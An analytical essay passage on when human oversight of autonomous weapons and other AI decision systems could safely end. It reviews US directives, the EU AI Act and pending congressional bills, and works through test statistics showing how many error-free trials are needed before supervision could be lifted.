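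Under the plan, the change in the human role depended on more than speed. Political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes. The drones would have to gradually reach "a level of trust approaching that of humans". Commanders would set how much a drone could do alone for each type of mission, and people could override it instantly. An override cannot stop a decision that takes a microsecond, so in practice people could only change the settings between decisions. The plan used 2047 as a horizon for the technology but set no date for the change in the human role. Less than five years later, the Air Force replaced the whole document with its *RPA Vector* (2014).

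Other American military assessments pointed to 2030. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quoted a prediction from them, found by Human Rights Watch, that humans would by then be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, expects armies by that year to have AI "staff officers" that never sleep, and command software that directs weapons with little or no human involvement. He did not propose that human approval should end then. The same article quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

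In 2011, the British defence ministry forecast that AI would be able to handle distinction and proportionality by 2026. That date has arrived, and nobody has published a test showing that a weapon can do this as well as a soldier.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium with no fixed length. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he called on states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework for them. He wanted to prevent steps "that may be difficult to reverse later". He also put the burden of proof on anyone who wished to use such weapons, but thought the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. His moratorium could therefore have ended in either permission or a ban. Thirteen years later,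 states have not agreed on a framework, and armies have gone on developing the weapons because the moratorium was only a recommendation.

Companies are no more specific about how long oversight should last. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reports assurances from technology firms that people will always have a role, but suggests the promise could turn out to be "just a placeholder".

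### Expiry dates and reviews

The first American directive on autonomous weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required officials to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon reissued it in 2017 without changing its substance and replaced it in January 2023 with the present version, valid for up to ten years.

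These dates come from a general rule that the Pentagon must update or cancel all its directives within ten years, and are unrelated to how fast AI improves. If the directive lapsed, its requirement for human judgement would lapse too, even if the weapons were no more reliable than before. Governments rarely wait for such rules to expire, however. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, more than six years before the present version expires.

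The EU's AI Act sets no expiry date for human oversight, but it does require regular reviews. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the list's broad headings and the system of supervision by 2 August 2028, evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years. It may take a use off the list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Act's duty of human oversight would then end for that use. But the Act sets no error rate that would show the risk had gone. The first reports may also have little evidence to draw on, because the 2028 report, if the review dates stand, is due eight months after the postponed duties start to apply to credit, benefits and hiring.

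The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Don Beyer and members of both parties introduced in July 2026, has the clearest end date in the US Congress. For five years after becoming law, it would require anyone using an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to verify its targets with a second source not produced by AI alone. The bill's main duty, to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, has no end date. Missile defence is exempt from both duties.

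The bill does not explain the choice of five years, and neither do its sponsors in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In a press release, Beyer said that no machine should "ever" have the power to decide on its own to kill someone, which supports the permanent duty but not the temporary one. A deadline does at least force a debate, since Congress could extend the check. But the bill would leave Congress poorly prepared for that debate, because it requires only one report, after one year, on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The report need not cover whether the prevented strikes would have hit the wrong people, so Congress would not learn how many lives the check had saved.

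Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement and supervision. The defence secretary could waive the ban for a particular system for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. The waiver would expire unless the secretary renewed it. The bill's ban on using AI to launch a nuclear weapon has no waiver.

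I think this is the best end condition in any of these texts, because it names a standard and restores human control by default. But it would be hard to apply, because nobody has published such a comparison. The measure also misses some of the worst mistakes. If a commander wrongly believes that a family's house is a barracks, a machine that destroys it has done what he intended. The secretary would also be judging his own department's tests.

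U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would put the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who does not work for the offices that develop weapons, in charge of testing. The director would have to certify any weapon that can attack without supervision before the armed forces field it. Before certification, testers playing the enemy would try to jam and deceive the weapon, and they would test it again after any significant software update. The bill sets an end date only for its regular written reports to Congress, which would stop after six years.

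Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence act. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on that draft, and on 22 July the House passed its own version of the act, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

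### From clean trials to years

Suppose a government will let a weapon attack without approval once testers are 95% confident that its error rate is below some limit. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system makes no errors in n trials, testers can rule out any error rate p that would give such a run a 5% chance or less. The chance of an error-free run is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows how long it takes to rule out an error rate at 50 staged trials a week.

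| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 11.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 115 years |

How long human oversight should last depends on how fast people can test the weapon. Using ten test ranges instead of one would cut the time from 11.5 years to 14 months. Simulators can run a million trials overnight, but they show only how the weapon behaves in the simulator. Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting its test office's budget by two-thirds. If the number of trials fell in proportion, the 14 months would become nearly three and a half years.

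A test that allows no errors can fail a machine that is safer than soldiers. The imaginary checkpoint machine wrongly kills four people in 10,000 encounters, while soldiers wrongly kill ten. To show that the machine is better, a test must show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the machine has only a 30% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. A longer test can allow some errors. In 10,000 trials, the machine could make up to four errors and still meet the 95% standard, and it has about a 63% chance of doing so. At 50 trials a week, that test would take nearly four years.

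The clean-run rule is too easy to pass if developers can keep trying. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If 20 companies submit weapons that bad, on average one will pass by luck. Testers therefore need to record every attempt, including the failures.

### What sends the count back to zero

When developers replace the model inside a weapon, the earlier test results are for a different weapon. Suppose a new version arrives every six months. At 50 trials a week, each version completes 1,300 before it is replaced. That is enough to rule out an error rate of about 1 in 430 or higher, but not a lower one, even if the programme runs for decades. Proving an error rate below 1 in 10,000 within six months would take more than 1,150 trials a week. An army could instead keep the version it has tested, but it would also keep that version's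 known faults. Testers might carry over some evidence after a small change, such as a corrected map, but this is less safe after retraining a neural network, because its behaviour may change in situations the retraining did not target.

An enemy can also make the old trials obsolete without anyone changing the weapon. Trials show how the weapon handles the vehicles, weather and decoys the testers thought of. If the enemy then builds a decoy that turns the weapon towards farm tractors, nobody knows the new error rate, and the enemy will keep using the decoy because it works. The 2023 directive already calls for a new senior review if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects change substantially. Slotkin's bill would require only a new notice to Congress, and only if someone had modified the weapon.

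Errors that occur together also reduce what the trials are worth. Suppose that testers, to save time, run 3,000 trials in 30 daily batches of 100, with the same light, ground and vehicles all day. Survey statisticians use a correction for this:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the batch size, and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 trials are as informative as about 275 independent ones, and the testers can rule out only error rates above roughly 1 in 90. If ρ is 1, they are as informative as 30 independent trials, one for each day, and the weapon could be wrong one time in ten.

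### When the safety drivers left

Driverless cars are the best-known dangerous machines from which companies have removed a human supervisor. At first every test car carried a safety driver who could take the wheel, but in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had begun removing safety drivers from some of its cars in Arizona in 2017.

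In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, use Waymo's driverless cars to argue against a rigid rule that a person must approve every attack. They cite an analysis of 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with passengers but no driver. The cars had fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or were suspected of causing serious injuries than human drivers did in a matched comparison. Wesley and Poynton accept that war is not transportation. They argue more narrowly that people come to judge a technology by its results and stop asking whether it works the way a human does.

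The mileage is good evidence about injuries but not about deaths, which are much rarer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the 3/n reasoning to driverless cars. There were then about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of that.

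Waymo also collected those miles after it had removed the safety drivers. It based that decision on less direct evidence, from supervised driving and simulations, and started in a few areas before expanding to others. This is reasonable when most failures are minor collisions that someone will report. It is much less reasonable for a weapon, because its failures kill people, often in places where nobody can investigate. An enemy would also try to make the weapon fail, whereas other drivers aren't trying to make Waymo's cars crash.

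A government can bring human supervisors back after an accident, as California did with the driverless car company Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a driver but let it keep testing with safety drivers. The state could do this quickly because it issues separate permits for the two, and because the cars still had steering wheels. If a weapon had no controls for an operator, a government's only choice would be to stop using it.

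### Fast and slow forecasts

Petraeus's 2030 and the Air Force's 2047 can represent a fast and a slow view of military AI. Both are dates by which a machine might be able to do the work, and testers cannot start trials until that machine exists. If a weapon that chose targets well appeared at the start of 2030, testers running 50 trials a week could show by early 2031 that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. They would need until the middle of 2041 to show that it was below 1 in 10,000. If the same weapon appeared in 2047, they could show the 1 in 10,000 rate in 2058.

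The number of clean trials required depends on the error limit the government sets, so a better machine does not shorten this wait. Even a perfect machine would need 30,000 clean trials to show that it errs less than once in 10,000 tries. Fast progress may delay the proof, because developers who release a better model every six months restart the count each time. Progress would speed up the proof only if it also made testing faster, for instance by producing simulators realistic enough to replace some range trials.

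Wesley and Poynton illustrate how far capability and reliability can differ with an example from General John Murray, the former head of US Army Futures Command. He recalled that a soldier could qualify as a tank gunner after telling friend from foe on 80% of a set of flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The machine is clearly better at recognising vehicles, but it is still wrong about 12 times in 1,000, and a gunner in a real tank can ask his commander or wait for a better view. Neither score measures how the soldier or the machine would respond to a crew trying to surrender.

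### Ending too early and ending too late

At a public discussion in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a plane on its way to bomb South Korea with no time for a human decision. According to Axios, he asked, "how sure do you have to be?" The answer depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

In the invented benefits agency, checking every recommendation was worth $40 more per case than not checking if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, and $8 less if 1% were. Suppose the managers do not know which error rate is the true one. If q is the chance that it is 1%, ending the checks pays only if

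8q > 40(1 − q), or q > 83%.

The agency should therefore keep checking until it is at least 83% sure. For Altman's bomber or an incoming missile, waiting may be the worse mistake, so a commander can act on less certainty.

Delay can also lead to more deaths if the machine is better than soldiers. Suppose there are 10,000 encounters a year at the checkpoints. If the machine would wrongly kill four people a year where soldiers kill ten, each year of waiting means six more deaths, and the test that lasts nearly four years means about 23. If the machine would instead kill 30, putting it into service immediately means 20 more deaths a year, or about 77 if nobody notices for as long as the test would have taken. With these figures, the test is worth the delay if there is at least a 23% chance that the machine is the one that kills 30. I would put the chance of a machine being that bad above 23%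 for any weapon that nobody has measured in realistic conditions. If an army could detect a bad machine within weeks, the case for starting early on a small scale would be much stronger.

Ending human oversight too late is usually easier to correct than ending it too early. A government can remove unneeded supervisors within a month, but if it removes them too soon, it may find that they have left or forgotten how to do the work. Some members of Congress have considered this loss of skills. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", and Kelly's bill would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets by hand.

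### An end condition for each use

Wesley and Poynton want the standard to vary with the risk. They think a system that defends a ship against missiles needs less direct human review than a drone looking for individuals in a city. They would rule out autonomous nuclear launch entirely. The table outlines end conditions along these lines.

| Use | Who tests, and what they count | Who decides | What brings people back |
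|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and loan decisions | Outside auditors decide a random sample of cases again and count the wrongful refusals | A regulator, after publishing the results | A new model, or too many errors in the monthly sample |
| Defence against incoming missiles | A military test office counts missiles missed and friendly aircraft fired at | The defence minister, who leaves operators a veto | A shot at a friendly aircraft, or more air traffic nearby |
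| Attacks on military equipment far from civilians | The test office, with a team playing the enemy, counts attacks on wrong objects | The minister, for a year at a time, with notice to the legislature | New software, new decoys or a wrongful strike |
| Attacks on people or in towns | The test office compares the machine with trained soldiers on the same scenes | The legislature, by a public vote | The same events, or the end of the year |
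| Nuclear launch | Nobody | Nobody; the requirement stays | The question does not arise |

People who want permanent human control would reject the row on attacks on people. For everyone else, it should be the last row to change.

The benefits agency would have a much shorter wait than an army. It does best without checks once fewer than about 1.7% of recommendations are wrong. If the true rate is 1%, auditors could show that it is below this limit by checking about 1,200 cases and finding 12 wrong. At half an hour per case, five auditors would finish in three weeks. An army that wanted to rule out a rate of one wrongful attack in 10,000 would need the 11.5 years shown in the earlier table, or many more test ranges.

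People can keep making targeting decisions while a machine is being tested. The machine records which target it would have attacked, officers decide without seeing its answer, and testers compare both with what was there. Testers know this in staged trials because they arranged the scene, but in a real war they often never find out who was in a building. Battlefield records therefore cannot replace staged trials.

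Kelly's bill would set up a central record of incidents, including near misses such as cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. If near misses are ten times as common as wrongful attacks, this record will usually reveal a worsening system much sooner than a record of wrongful attacks alone. The bill is modeled on aviation safety reporting and would protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns.

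After human approval ends, someone must still check a sample of decisions. Suppose an agency re-examines 50 random decisions a week and restores human approval if it finds two errors in four weeks. If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the chance of a false alarm in a given four-week period is about 2%. If the error rate rises to 1 in 100, the rule has about a 59% chance of catching the change within the first four weeks. For weapons, the table uses a stricter rule that restores human approval after a single wrongful strike, because waiting for a second means accepting more deaths.

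Governments should write these triggers down before they end the requirement. During a war, officers who depend on a weapon will find reasons to keep it running, and a minister who approved it may not want to admit a mistake. The armed forces must also be physically able to restore human approval, which requires working radio links, controls that still let a person hold fire, and enough operators with recent practice to take over the next morning.
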